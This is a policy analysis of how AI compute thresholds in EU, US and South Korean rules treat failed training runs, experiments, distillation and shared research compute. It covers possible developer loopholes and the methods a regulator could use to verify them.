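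BSA complains that the draft doesn't define "substantial contribution", though it is mainly worried about fine-tuning, not failed runs. A company that modifies someone else's model enough to bring it within the rules would take on all the safety duties, including for training it had no part in. BSA objects that such a company can't see the base model's training data or test results. The company presumably wouldn't know which of the original developer's runs had failed either, so it might be unable to work out what it could exclude.

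The ministry may still change its approach. In March 2026 it launched a research group to review the AI Basic Act. BSA, a member, expects the group to consider whether cumulative compute is still a suitable measure, and asked the ministry to delay the notice until the review ends.

An abandoned run is unlikely to trigger the Korean duties by itself. The second condition refers to AI that someone has built and operates, and that description is hard to apply to a model that never left the training cluster. The duties could apply if the developer kept the model and used it internally.

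### How the rules compare

| Text | Status | Does the count include failed runs? | Can one abandoned run trigger a duty? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | In force | Not mentioned, probably excluded unless the developer reuses the weights | Yes, starting a run intended to pass 10^26 makes someone a frontier developer |
| New York RAISE Act, June 2025 version | Replaced | Excluded from the cost test, not mentioned in the operations test | Probably not, unless the run had already passed both thresholds |
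| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The same as California | Yes, if someone develops, deploys or operates the model at least partly in New York |
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | Not mentioned | Yes, companies had to report ongoing and planned training |
| Commerce Department reporting rule | Proposed in 2024, not finalised before the order's revocation | Included if a single run passes 10^26, but not added to other runs | Yes, and so can a plan for one |
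| AI Diffusion Framework | Commerce announced its rescission in May 2025 | Not mentioned | Only if the developer exports the saved weights |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Not mentioned | Yes, some duties would have applied before training began |
| South Korea's draft notice | Under consultation in August 2026 | Included by default, but excludable if they didn't substantially improve performance | Probably not, if nobody operates the model |

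## Do failed runs make the final model more capable?

What developers learn from failed runs often improves the final model. But the compute used in a failed run is a poor guide to the size of that improvement, and a threshold meant to identify capable models should use a measure that tracks capability. This is a stronger reason to exclude failed runs than developers' usual one, that nothing from those runs ends up in the released model.

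### What reaches the weights

*Measuring Training Compute*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, gives the usual argument for excluding failed runs. The Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, recommends leaving out discarded versions and branches of a model because information from them is "not explicitly included in the final model".

The word "explicitly" is an important qualification. A discarded branch isn't in the final weights, but the developer may have chosen the final settings because of it. The Forum also leaves out recomputation (repeating calculations to save memory), but for a different reason, which is that it doesn't make the model more capable. That reason doesn't apply to every discarded branch, since some lead to a better model. The Forum's members benefit from a narrow count, so their agreement on one isn't strong evidence that it is right.

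Erben and colleagues reach the same result with a more detailed test. They start by counting all computation that directly contributes to updating the weights of the model that the developer deploys. For unclear cases, they ask two questions:

1. Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create inputs for training that are specific to the model and depend on its current state?

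If the answer to either is yes, the computation counts.

Their example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, shows why the second question is needed. The program used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move to search for good continuations, but only about 10^11 to train on the result. Counting only weight updates would therefore miss more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues count the search because its results suited the program's play at that moment and would have been much less useful for training a different model.

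Applied to the kinds of runs in the public records, the test gives these results:

| Computing | Updates the final weights? | Creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state? | Counts? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A small scaling experiment | No | No | No |
| SmolLM3's abandoned run | No | No | No |
| Steps lost in a crash | No, the updates are gone | No | No |
| A short test branching off the main run to choose its next data | No | Arguably | No, but only because the study excludes discarded branches by name |
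| A model's poor attempts at a task during reinforcement learning | Generating them doesn't | Yes | Yes |
| Marin's unstable run | Yes | Not needed | Yes |

The fourth row is awkward because Erben and colleagues count "active learning", in which a developer selects data based on the model's current performance, and Hugging Face did something similar by hand when it tested data mixtures on a checkpoint from SmolLM3's main run. The study's annex also describes excluded work as something that could happen at any point without affecting the outcome of training, but a sweep that sets the learning rate is useless after the final run.

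The study is less strict about some failed runs whose weights the developer reuses. If a developer averages the weights of several models, Erben and colleagues would count any shared training once and add the rest. They would treat a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, differently. If a developer built one from ten existing models trained with 10^25 FLOP each, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, giving 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26, because combining models doesn't add up their capabilities. They acknowledge that developers could use this rule to hide compute.

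They ignore discarded branches on the grounds that experiments advance the field more than they advance any one model. This fits Hugging Face, which published its mistakes, but it is much less convincing for a company that keeps its results secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates how closely companies guard what they know. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR, an outside evaluator, had found most informative, saying it could "accelerate other AI developers". The redactions concern research in general, and METR doesn't single out failed runs. Still, a lesson that only one company knows can give that company's model an advantage, so it is odd to credit it to the field.

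### Lessons that improve the final run

The public records contain clear cases of experiments improving a final model. Hugging Face found a fault through SmolLM3's abandoned run, and fixing it improved the released model, though a smaller experiment might have revealed the same fault. Marin's two failed rescue attempts led the project towards the design change that worked.

Lessons from failed runs have a large effect across the field. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model trained with 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP would match one trained a year earlier with 10^26. Much of that improvement comes from experiments, including ones that showed developers what to avoid.

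Anyone who reads "contributed to the model's capabilities" literally should count experiments, which is why the European Commission needed a separate exemption for lessons learnt by humans. Saying that experiments contributed nothing isn't enough to justify leaving them out.

### Two companies with the same model

Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP on experiments and a failed full-size run, settles on a recipe, and trains a model with another 6 × 10^25 FLOP. It then publishes the architecture, data, settings and code, and a second company repeats the final run exactly.

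The two models are equally capable, so if one can help someone write malware, the other can help equally well. A final-run rule treats them alike. Under a whole-project rule, however, the first company's total is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, above the thresholds in California and New York, while the second company's is 6 × 10^25, well below them.

The first company's experiments improved both models. But once the recipe is known, knowing how much compute it took to find doesn't help predict what the model can do. The total also doesn't show whether a company's experiments improved its recipe. A third company might waste 5 × 10^25 FLOP training on corrupted data, notice the problem, and then do the same final run. Its total would equal the first company's, even though it learned only to check its data.

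Leading companies, however, don't publish their complete training recipes. Those that experiment more may well have better recipes, in which case a project's total compute would give a regulator some information that the final run's compute doesn't. One test would be to compare models with equally large final runs and see whether those with more experiments behind them score higher. Outsiders can't do this because hardly any developer publishes compute figures for both the final run and the whole project.

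Even if earlier experiments made the final model more capable, failed runs might not. A useful ablation and a failed full-size run both add to the compute total, but a company that needs three attempts at its final run is probably less skilled than one that needs only one. Counting failed runs could therefore make the less skilled developer's model look more capable.

### The price of a published lesson

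Real developers are often in the second company's position for at least part of their recipe. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each, he estimated the compute used for the experiments in the original paper. The table compares some of his estimates with the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used in the final run of the largest Llama 3 model.

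| Innovation | What it does | Experiments (FLOP) | Share of Llama 3's final run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | Provides the basic architecture of most language models | 4.0 × 10^19 | 0.0001% |
| FlashAttention | Computes the same results faster and with less memory | 6.2 × 10^20 | 0.002% |
| Llama 3 scaling laws | Set the size of the model and the amount of data | 6.6 × 10^22 | 0.2% |
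| Chinchilla scaling laws | Show how to divide compute between model size and data | 1.05 × 10^23 | 0.3% |
| Multi-token prediction | Trains a model to predict several tokens ahead | 3.85 × 10^23 | 1.0% |
| All 36 added together | | about 1.5 × 10^24 | 4% |

The amount of compute used to learn a lesson has little to do with the lesson's importance. The experiments behind the transformer took about a millionth of the compute of Llama 3's final run. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible amount, mostly because they are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, which a developer can check in a few training steps. If a regulator added up experimental compute to measure know-how, the total would mostly reflect a few papers whose experiments used a lot of compute.

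Developers also differ in how many of the experiments behind their models they run themselves. Barnett lists 17 innovations for DeepSeek-V3, five of which DeepSeek developed itself, and the experiments for those five used about 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour and 25% utilisation, the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for the final run buys roughly 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting those experiments would therefore raise DeepSeek-V3's total by about a fifth. A competitor could take all five ideas from DeepSeek's papers without adding any of that experimental compute to its own model's total.

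We can learn little about failed runs from these estimates, because Barnett counted only the experiments reported in the papers. He therefore calls his figures a lower bound on the compute researchers used. He also left out much of the later work of checking that an idea still works in larger models.

A developer that reads a paper may still have to experiment. Hugging Face found that a published recommendation about code didn't suit SmolLM3. The second company in the example avoids experimenting only because it copies the whole run. A developer that changes the data or the size of the model has to repeat some of the tests.

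Experiments are also using more compute. Excluding innovations that took negligible compute, Barnett found that the compute used to develop each one was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a typical innovation will take 10^24 FLOP in 2028. The gap in total compute between a company that runs its own experiments and one that reads about the results would then widen, without a matching gap in their models' capability.

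### A wider count would need a new number

A threshold is useful only if regulators know roughly what kind of model it corresponds to, and that knowledge comes mostly from final runs. Erben and colleagues illustrate the link with data on 231 language models, in which larger training runs tend to give a lower loss. Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute by adding its pre-training and post-training, leaving out other uses such as generating synthetic data. No comparable dataset exists for the total compute used by whole projects.

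Heim and Koessler object on these grounds even to counting post-training compute, though they accept that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They want regulators to account for these gains when setting the threshold. Their objection is weaker now that post-training makes up more of the final run. It is much stronger for failed runs, because nobody has published even a rough relationship between the compute in a developer's failed runs and the capability of its next model.

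Counting failed runs and experiments toward a 10^26 FLOP threshold would effectively lower it, by a different factor for each developer. A regulator could try to compensate by raising the threshold. If every project used in total five times the compute of its final run, a threshold of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for the whole project would cover the same models as a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for the final run.

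The multiplier from final-run compute to total compute varies widely. In dollars, OpenAI's total for 2024 was 10.4 times the figure for its final runs, while the total for Hugging Face's SmolLM3, in chip-hours, was 1.6 times that of its main run. If those ratios held in FLOP for large models, a threshold of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on total compute would cover a developer like OpenAI once its final run passed 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, but one like Hugging Face only above 3.1 × 10^26. That 6.5-fold difference is more than a year's growth at the four- to fivefold annual rate that Erben and colleagues report.

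They think smaller errors, such as counting a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP as 4 × 10^25, don't matter much because thresholds work on the scale of factors of ten. But OpenAI's ratio is about ten, which is large enough to matter on that scale.

The existing thresholds are only loosely calibrated too. Erben and colleagues suggest that the EU probably chose 10^25 to match the most advanced models of the time. The researcher Sara Hooker has argued that both 10^25 and 10^26 lack a clear scientific justification, and Erben and colleagues respond by proposing a better method for setting thresholds, without defending the numbers. Still, regulators can look up which models had final runs above 10^25 and what those models can do, but they would be guessing for a whole-project threshold.

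More disclosure could help calibrate a count that includes failed runs. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that a better understanding of how models are produced would help relate inputs such as compute to outputs such as capabilities. Calibration would require total project compute for many models from several companies, with the failed runs listed separately.

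### If final-run compute is a weak guide too

The arguments for a final-run rule depend on final-run compute being a reasonable guide to capability, but it is becoming a less reliable one. In a 2025 essay, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind noted that pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act, and they described three ways in which the total is now misleading.

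Some training compute improves a model's capabilities much more than other compute. *Reasoning training* is post-training that teaches a model to work through problems at length. OpenAI probably made o1 by giving GPT-4o this training. GPT-4o scored 48% on a benchmark of difficult science questions and o1 scored 77%, although o1 also spent longer on each answer. Epoch AI estimated that the extra training probably used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training.

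The usual totals also leave out some computing that affects the final model. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of its teacher model's capabilities but took 3% as much compute to train as its teacher. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took the equivalent of about 25% of the model's pre-training compute. Developers also train reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

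The last problem is that a developer can make a model much more useful after training, without adding any training compute, by giving it tools such as web search or a place to run code.

Newer figures support this. In December 2026, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan compared several OpenAI models' pre-training loss with their scores on a general capability index, IT之家 reported. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, about 0.90, but scored 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, a model many people had found disappointing.

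None of this shows that adding failed runs would help. The total already includes the compute for reasoning training, and the problem is that it counts every operation equally. Failed runs would add many operations that do little or nothing for the model, so the most productive compute would make up an even smaller share of the total.

Distillation, private synthetic data and reward models are a reason to count more compute, but only because they affect the weights in a way that a written lesson can't. In the two-company example, the second company could replace the first one's failed runs by reading a paper about them, but it couldn't replace a teacher model that way because it would need the teacher's outputs. This argument does support counting one kind of unreleased run, in which the developer shelves a model and then uses it to teach a smaller one. The EU's guidelines leave that compute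 out.

A better argument for counting experiments is that companies use them to find better algorithms, so counting them might capture gains that the final run's compute doesn't reflect. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks many recent gains in capability came from better algorithms and not just more compute. But Barnett's figures suggest that the compute used in experiments is a poor measure of these gains, since some of the most valuable ideas take almost no compute to test and anyone can use them after publication.

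Lowering the threshold as algorithms improve is simpler. According to the 2025 essay, periodic updates could deal with better pre-training algorithms if those were the only change. Erben and colleagues are more reluctant to lower the threshold because that would also bring in many older models. They would rather rely on the Commission's power to designate individual models.

McCandlish wants a lower threshold. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 FLOP for models from large developers, and he expects this threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. He also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a single run.

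Other proposals rely less on compute. The 2025 essay suggests better compute metrics, more thorough testing, and rules for particular uses of AI or for whole organisations. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, with revenue and spending thresholds to bring in very large developers. A spending threshold that covered all of a company's computing would include failed runs, so nobody would need to decide which model those runs had improved.

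## Could leaving out failed runs let a developer stay under a threshold?

Leaving out a run that really failed does little to help a developer evade a threshold, because such a run barely improves the released model. The risk is that a developer calls a run a failure and then uses what it produced. The most direct way to do this is to reuse the weights, and existing rules count the compute from that run. They mostly leave out the compute used to train a large model that then teaches a smaller one, which is a much bigger gap.

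### The case for counting everything

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues in detail for a whole-project rule, which would count all the computing and technical costs of developing a model. It argues that any narrower rule gives developers a reason to move work into whatever the rule leaves out.

They would even count work that never fed into the final model, such as the rejected versions when a developer trains several models with different settings and keeps the best. They argue that excluding this work, as the Frontier Model Forum recommends, would create a loophole. The Forum represents developers, while its critics have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. Schreier works for the institute, and it funds Casper and Bailey.

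Their main example is DeepSeek-V3, whose reported cost of under $6 million left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model whose outputs DeepSeek had used to improve V3. That omission is substantial, but R1 wasn't a failed run, so the example supports counting teacher models more than counting failed runs.

Casper and colleagues would let a developer leave out the compute behind free, open resources from others, such as a downloaded dataset, since that compute is often impossible to trace and anyone can use the result. Regulators could still count the compute behind anything the developer itself had released in the previous six months or so, to stop it from publishing a half-finished model and then treating it as free. Companies that formally work together on a model would count as one developer.

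The other exemption is for work done only to reduce risks to society, such as testing a model for national security risks, as long as it doesn't also make the model more capable. Developers would have to justify each exemption in an itemised report that a regulator could audit. Casper and colleagues also want separate thresholds for cost and compute. If there were only a compute threshold, a developer could stay under it by paying people to write training data instead of generating it with a model.

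Basic research is an acknowledged grey area in the principles. If a company invents a technique and later uses it in a model, it isn't clear whether the research is part of that model's development. The reports are meant to show how each developer has handled the question, but two similar companies could both follow the principles honestly and report very different totals. At OpenAI in 2024, about nine-tenths of spending on R&D compute went to something other than final runs, and nobody outside the company knows how much of that was basic research.

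### How a discarded run could still be useful

Suppose a developer has 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to use and wants to stay below a threshold of 10^26. It trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, declares the run a failure, and trains another from scratch with 9 × 10^25. If nothing from the first run is used in the second, the released model is as good as any other trained the same way with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer has wasted 40% of its compute. To get around the threshold, it has to transfer something valuable from the discarded run to the released model.

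Weights are the most obvious thing to transfer from a discarded run, and the rules cover them best. If the released model started from the discarded run's weights, the total would probably be 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP under both the European Commission's guidelines and California's definition.

Reusing weights can still save a developer a lot of compute, but the saving doesn't depend on whether failed runs count. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes *model expansion*, in which a developer builds a large model around the weights of a small one. In one experiment the paper cites, training the small model took 1% of the total compute, and the large model needed only about half the usual compute to reach the same performance. Calling the small run a failure would exclude only that 1% from the count.

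A developer could also apply lessons from earlier runs to the final one. The EU guidelines exempt lessons that humans learn, and the American laws don't mention lessons at all. A developer could therefore do more experiments, hoping to need a smaller final run. A regulator would struggle to tell this apart from ordinary research, which is also meant to make final runs more efficient.

Training several full-size models and keeping the best is a poor way to exploit the exemption, at least if the models differ only by chance. Pistillo and Villalobos put the random variation in loss at about 1% (one standard deviation), and calculate that lowering the loss by 2% takes 14.4% more compute. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the best of three models will on average have a loss about 0.85% below the mean. By the same formula, that is equivalent to multiplying the compute by:

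0.9915^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.06

The developer has tripled its compute for a gain worth about 6%. If the three models had deliberately different designs, the best could be further ahead, but the developer could usually find the best design with smaller experiments that use much less compute.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a rule that would count some of these lessons. It would include every computation whose result could have changed the model, and all the earlier computations that fed into those, stopping wherever a human had significantly changed the input. A failed run would count if a program read the results and set the next run's learning rate, but not if an engineer studied the run and designed something new. The EU's exemption for lessons learnt by humans raises a similar issue, but this rule would also require someone to decide which human changes are significant. An engineer who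 approves a program's suggestion without altering it probably hasn't made a significant change.

A discarded model can also generate training data for its replacement, and the EU guidelines don't count the compute that trained the discarded model. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, compared with six for training on one. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters has trained on 15 trillion tokens and then generates 1 trillion tokens of private data:

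Training the model: 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Generating the data: 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23 FLOP

Only the second figure counts towards the new model's total, and it is about 2% of the compute behind the data. If the developer published the data, even that 2% wouldn't count, though Casper and colleagues' exception for recent releases would prevent this. California and New York list only the original training run and later changes to the model, so they probably don't count data generation at all.

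### Distillation is a bigger gap than failed runs

Pistillo and Villalobos describe how a developer could train a teacher model above the threshold, never release it, and sell a distilled "student" trained below it. They call the teacher an "incognito" model. The teacher isn't a failed run in the ordinary sense, since it does what the developer wanted.

They estimate that distillation and similar techniques can cut the compute needed by up to about ten times. That figure is a rough upper estimate, and it relies partly on how much smaller students are than their teachers, which isn't the same as how much compute they save. In another of their comparisons, the best distilled models match ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. Many of the examples are also small models, far below any threshold. But even a 2.5-fold saving could let a developer match a model trained with 2 × 10^26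 FLOP by using only 8 × 10^25, which is below the American thresholds.

A law could count the compute used to train teacher models, whose outputs help train the final model, without counting failed runs, or it could count failed runs but not teachers. If it counted only failed runs, a developer could keep its teacher's compute out of the total by calling the teacher a success or by releasing it.

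Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two ways to close the gap. A law could cover any student model whose teacher model exceeded the threshold, whether or not the developer released the teacher. Or it could lower the threshold for students by the factor that distillation reduces compute, which they take to be ten. Covering students of large teachers seems better, because a tenfold cut would be far too large where distillation reduced compute only 2.5-fold. New York's legislators included a similar rule in the 2025 version of their law but later removed it.

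Erben and colleagues object to counting the compute used to train a teacher model, because nobody can measure how much of that training improved the student. Their example is UltraFeedback, a public dataset built from the outputs of 17 models, many from companies that haven't disclosed their compute. Their objection is a good reason to exempt public datasets, but less convincing when one company trains a teacher specifically to produce one student.

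In California, a company that used more than 10^26 FLOP to train an undisclosed teacher model would still be a frontier developer, but it wouldn't have to publish a transparency report when it released the student model.

The table shows which of these uses of compute the rules count towards the released model.

| Compute used for | EU guidelines | California and New York | Casper and colleagues' principles |
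| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training weights that the released model reuses | Counted | Probably counted | Counted |
| Generating the new model's training data | Counted, unless the data is public | Probably not counted | Counted, unless the developer published the data long enough beforehand |
| Training a teacher | Not counted | Probably not counted | Counted |
| Experiments that only taught the staff something | Not counted | Probably not counted | Counted, but basic research is a grey area |

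### What a whole-project rule would discourage

A whole-project rule would close more of these gaps, but it would also give a developer near the threshold a reason to avoid testing and restarting. Suppose a developer has used 5 × 10^25 FLOP on a run when it finds a serious fault, and restarting from scratch would take another 7 × 10^25. Under a final-run rule, only the second run would count, and the model would stay under the threshold. Under a whole-project rule, the total would be 1.2 × 10^26, which would bring the model within the law. The developer might patch the faulty model and release it instead. A company whose final run is already above the threshold has no such incentive.

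Safety experiments could suffer in the same way. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* similarly warned that counting later modifications might lead developers to avoid minor safety changes to a model just below the threshold. Casper and colleagues would address this by exempting work that only reduces risk. They acknowledge that companies may describe ordinary capability research as safety work, so they want each exemption to have an auditable justification.

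Erben and colleagues oppose exempting safety techniques, because safety is often hard to separate from capability and the same technique can improve both. In their case study of Tülu 405B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, training on preferred and rejected answers raised the model's average score across a range of tests from 58.2 to 61.2. Developers commonly use this training to make models follow people's wishes. Under Casper and colleagues' rule, it would have to count because it made the model more capable, even if safety had been the only motive.

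The EU guidelines' exemption for diagnostic work covers deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, but not training the model to refuse dangerous requests, because that training changes its weights. This rule is easier to apply than a test of the developer's motives, and it exempts the experiments that regulators most want developers to do. Counting the refusal training also adds little to a developer's total if it uses as little compute as Tülu's preference training, which took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train the original model.

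A broad safety exemption might not change a whole-project total much either. If the share of R&D compute that Anthropic used for safety in one week of July 2026 was typical, exempting all safety work would lower the company's total by about 6%. A reduction that small would matter only to developers close to the threshold, but the exemption is meant to reassure those developers.

Counting failed runs would also add to developers' record-keeping. The Allen Institute for AI made 813 development runs for its early OLMo models, and an itemised account would list every one. Casper and colleagues would accept reasonable estimates where exact figures aren't practical, much as accountants estimate the fair value of an asset. Erben and colleagues would go further and let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of training compute, unless the regulator asks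 about them. They also suggest accepting averages instead of a log for each chip, since a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes.

Counting failed runs may be less work than one would expect from the number of runs, because a developer could take its total chip-hours from its bills without deciding which runs had failed. It is harder to decide how much of a shared experiment to count toward each model.

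Itemised reports could also expose trade secrets. A list of large experiments, with the reasons for abandoning them, would save a competitor from repeating the failures. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* describes even the total compute used for a model as potentially "highly sensitive information". The European Commission has a legal duty to keep trade secrets confidential when it supervises companies, but the reports could still leak. Casper and colleagues concede that their principles may require compromises to be workable or politically acceptable.

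### How a regulator could check that a run failed

Before excluding a failed run, a regulator would want to know how large it was and whether anything from it went into the released model. Most proposed checks measure the size of runs but show little about what the developer did with the results.

Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the two standard estimates of compute, one based on the model's parameters and the other on chip time. In 23 cases where both were available, the estimates differed by an average factor of 1.4, with a standard deviation of 0.68. A failed run can widen the gap if the chip time includes it.

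But the normal gap between the two estimates is large enough to hide a second run of the same size. Suppose a final run takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP according to the parameter formula. The chip-time estimate would be 1.1 × 10^25 with an average gap, and 1.7 × 10^25 with a gap one standard deviation above average. A hidden second run could raise the chip-time estimate to 1.6 × 10^25, which wouldn't look unusual. If the developer reports chip time for the final run only, both estimates omit the hidden run and comparing them can't detect it, so the regulator needs chip time for everything the developer ran.

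Erben and colleagues' method could also lead a developer to count failed runs by accident, although they recommend ignoring discarded runs. They would compare the threshold with the geometric mean of the two estimates. In this example, including the second run in the chip-time estimate would give a mean of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold. The Commission's guidelines avoid this problem because they let a provider use a single method.

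Cloud companies have their own records of chip use. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that they estimate how much compute each customer uses. A customer's total is an upper limit on the size of any single run, so a customer that rented only enough chips for 9 × 10^25 FLOP can't have used them for a run of 10^26. But a total of 5 × 10^26 could come from one large training run, hundreds of experiments or serving many users. The cloud company could narrow this down by looking at how the customer used the chips. Tens of thousands of closely connected chips running for weeks would suggest a large training run.

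Those records might show that a run stopped early, but not why, or whether the developer kept the weights. They are also less useful if the developer owns its data centres, has close ties to the cloud company, or splits its work between several providers. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and Erben and colleagues doubt that EU law currently gives regulators clear authority to demand the records. They suggest that developers could volunteer the records to prove compliance.

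The developer's own logs give more evidence of why a run stopped. If the log is genuine, a loss that rises and stays high is good evidence that the run failed. But a healthy-looking log doesn't reliably show that the developer lied about a failure. SmolLM3's abandoned run looked healthy on its own, and a regulator who saw only its loss curve might have thought that Hugging Face had invented the failure.

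Saved checkpoints can show whether the final run reused weights from an earlier run. A regulator could take an early checkpoint, repeat some of the training with the same code and data, and see whether the result matched the next checkpoint. Repeating the first few steps would test whether the run really started from random weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses such checks and points out that a record of total compute would limit how much compute a developer could use to fake a training history. Storage shouldn't be a serious obstacle, since the weights of a 400-billion-parameter model take up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

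These checks aren't ready for routine use. Repeating a large training run doesn't give exactly the same result, so the regulator would have to allow for small differences. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes this approach as needing more research. Checkpoints also can't show where the training data came from. Erben and colleagues note that it is hard to tell whether a dataset contains synthetic data, let alone which model generated it, so a developer could still secretly use text generated by a discarded model.

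Future chips could make it harder to hide a run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes chips that produce signed measurements of the computing used in a training run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains how a developer could combine these measurements to prove that it hadn't trained a model above a threshold. The measurements would have to cover every workload and, with idle time included, add up to the full capacity of the developer's data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a less demanding version, in which data centre operators keep a register of workloads and show that enough of their chip-hours went to something other than a large training run.

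A complete account of chip use would suit a whole-project rule because the regulator would have less need to know which runs had failed. A final-run rule would still require evidence of which runs led to the released model. Such an account may not be possible for a long time. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that expert estimates for hardware that rival states could rely on range from two years, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars, to never.

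Regulators could also look for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, as Erben and colleagues recommend. This might reveal an undisclosed teacher model or reused weights, but a model trained with a better algorithm would also perform unusually well. The check couldn't show whether a developer had left out a run that contributed nothing to the final model, because such a run wouldn't affect performance.

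Employees may be the only people who know that a "failed" run was never meant to succeed, or that its outputs went into the next model's training data. EU law already protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. A whistleblower could tell a regulator which logs and checkpoints to request, but a developer isn't necessarily honest just because no one has complained.

Erben and colleagues want developers to keep documents on how the released model was trained, including the chips, their utilisation, the training time and the model's architecture. These documents wouldn't show what happened to a discarded run. To support leaving that run out of the count, a developer would also need to record when it started and stopped, how many chips it used and why it ended. The developer would need to keep the run's last checkpoint, the replacement's first checkpoint and a record of where the replacement's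 training data came from. The European Commission's guidelines don't specifically ask for any of this additional evidence.

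## How could experiments shared by several models be added up?

If failed runs count toward a threshold, regulators have to decide which model each run counts toward, even though a developer may have used the lessons of one run in several models. Suppose a developer releases two models, a larger one whose final run took 4 × 10^25 FLOP and a smaller one whose final run took 1 × 10^25. The developer also used 6 × 10^25 FLOP on experiments that informed both designs, and 2 × 10^25 on a full-size run that it abandoned. The total is 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, but whether the larger model exceeds a threshold of 10^26 depends on how much of the shared 8 × 10^25 counts toward that model.

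### Charging the shared compute

Let F be the compute of a model's final run and S the shared compute. Let n be the number of models that share it, and T the total compute of their final runs. In the example, S is 8 × 10^25, n is 2 and T is 5 × 10^25.

| Method | A model's total | Larger model | Smaller model | Both added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full charging | F + S | 1.2 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^26 |
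| Equal division | F + S ÷ n | 8 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| Proportional division | F + S × F ÷ T | 1.04 × 10^26 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| First release pays, larger model first | F + S for the first, F for the other | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| First release pays, smaller model first | The same | 4 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 |

The larger model is above 10^26 FLOP in three rows and below it in two, although its weights are the same in all five.

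In those three rows, the larger model is above the threshold only if the abandoned run is counted. Without that run, its total would be 8.8 × 10^25 under proportional division and exactly 10^26 under full charging or as the first release. The American laws apply only above 10^26. Under equal division, the model is below the threshold with or without the abandoned run.

A failed run often teaches a developer something that applies to other models, which is a reason not to count it only toward the model it was an attempt at. Hugging Face's abandoned run for SmolLM3, for example, led it to a fault in how it split a model across chips, and that fault could have damaged any later model it trained the same way. If the abandoned run were counted only toward the model it was an attempt at, and that was the larger model, dividing only the experiments equally would give 9 × 10^25 for the larger model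 and 4 × 10^25 for the smaller. Dividing them proportionally would give 1.08 × 10^26 and 2.2 × 10^25.

### How each method goes wrong

Counting a shared experiment in full toward each model best reflects how developers use what they learn, since a lesson used in one model is still fully available for the next. Existing rules already treat shared weights this way. If a developer fine-tunes two models from the same base, the base's pre-training counts in full toward both. Casper and colleagues want to count all the compute a developer used on the way to a system and don't propose dividing it between systems, so their principle also seems to imply counting shared experiments in full.

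The two totals then add up to 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, although the developer used only 1.3 × 10^26. This double counting doesn't matter if a regulator compares each model with the threshold separately, but it would mislead anyone who adds up the figures to estimate how much computing a company has used. Large research programmes create a more serious problem. If a developer's shared experiments came to more than 10^26 FLOP, every model that drew on them would exceed the threshold, even one small enough to run on a phone, so the threshold would identify large developers instead of capable models.

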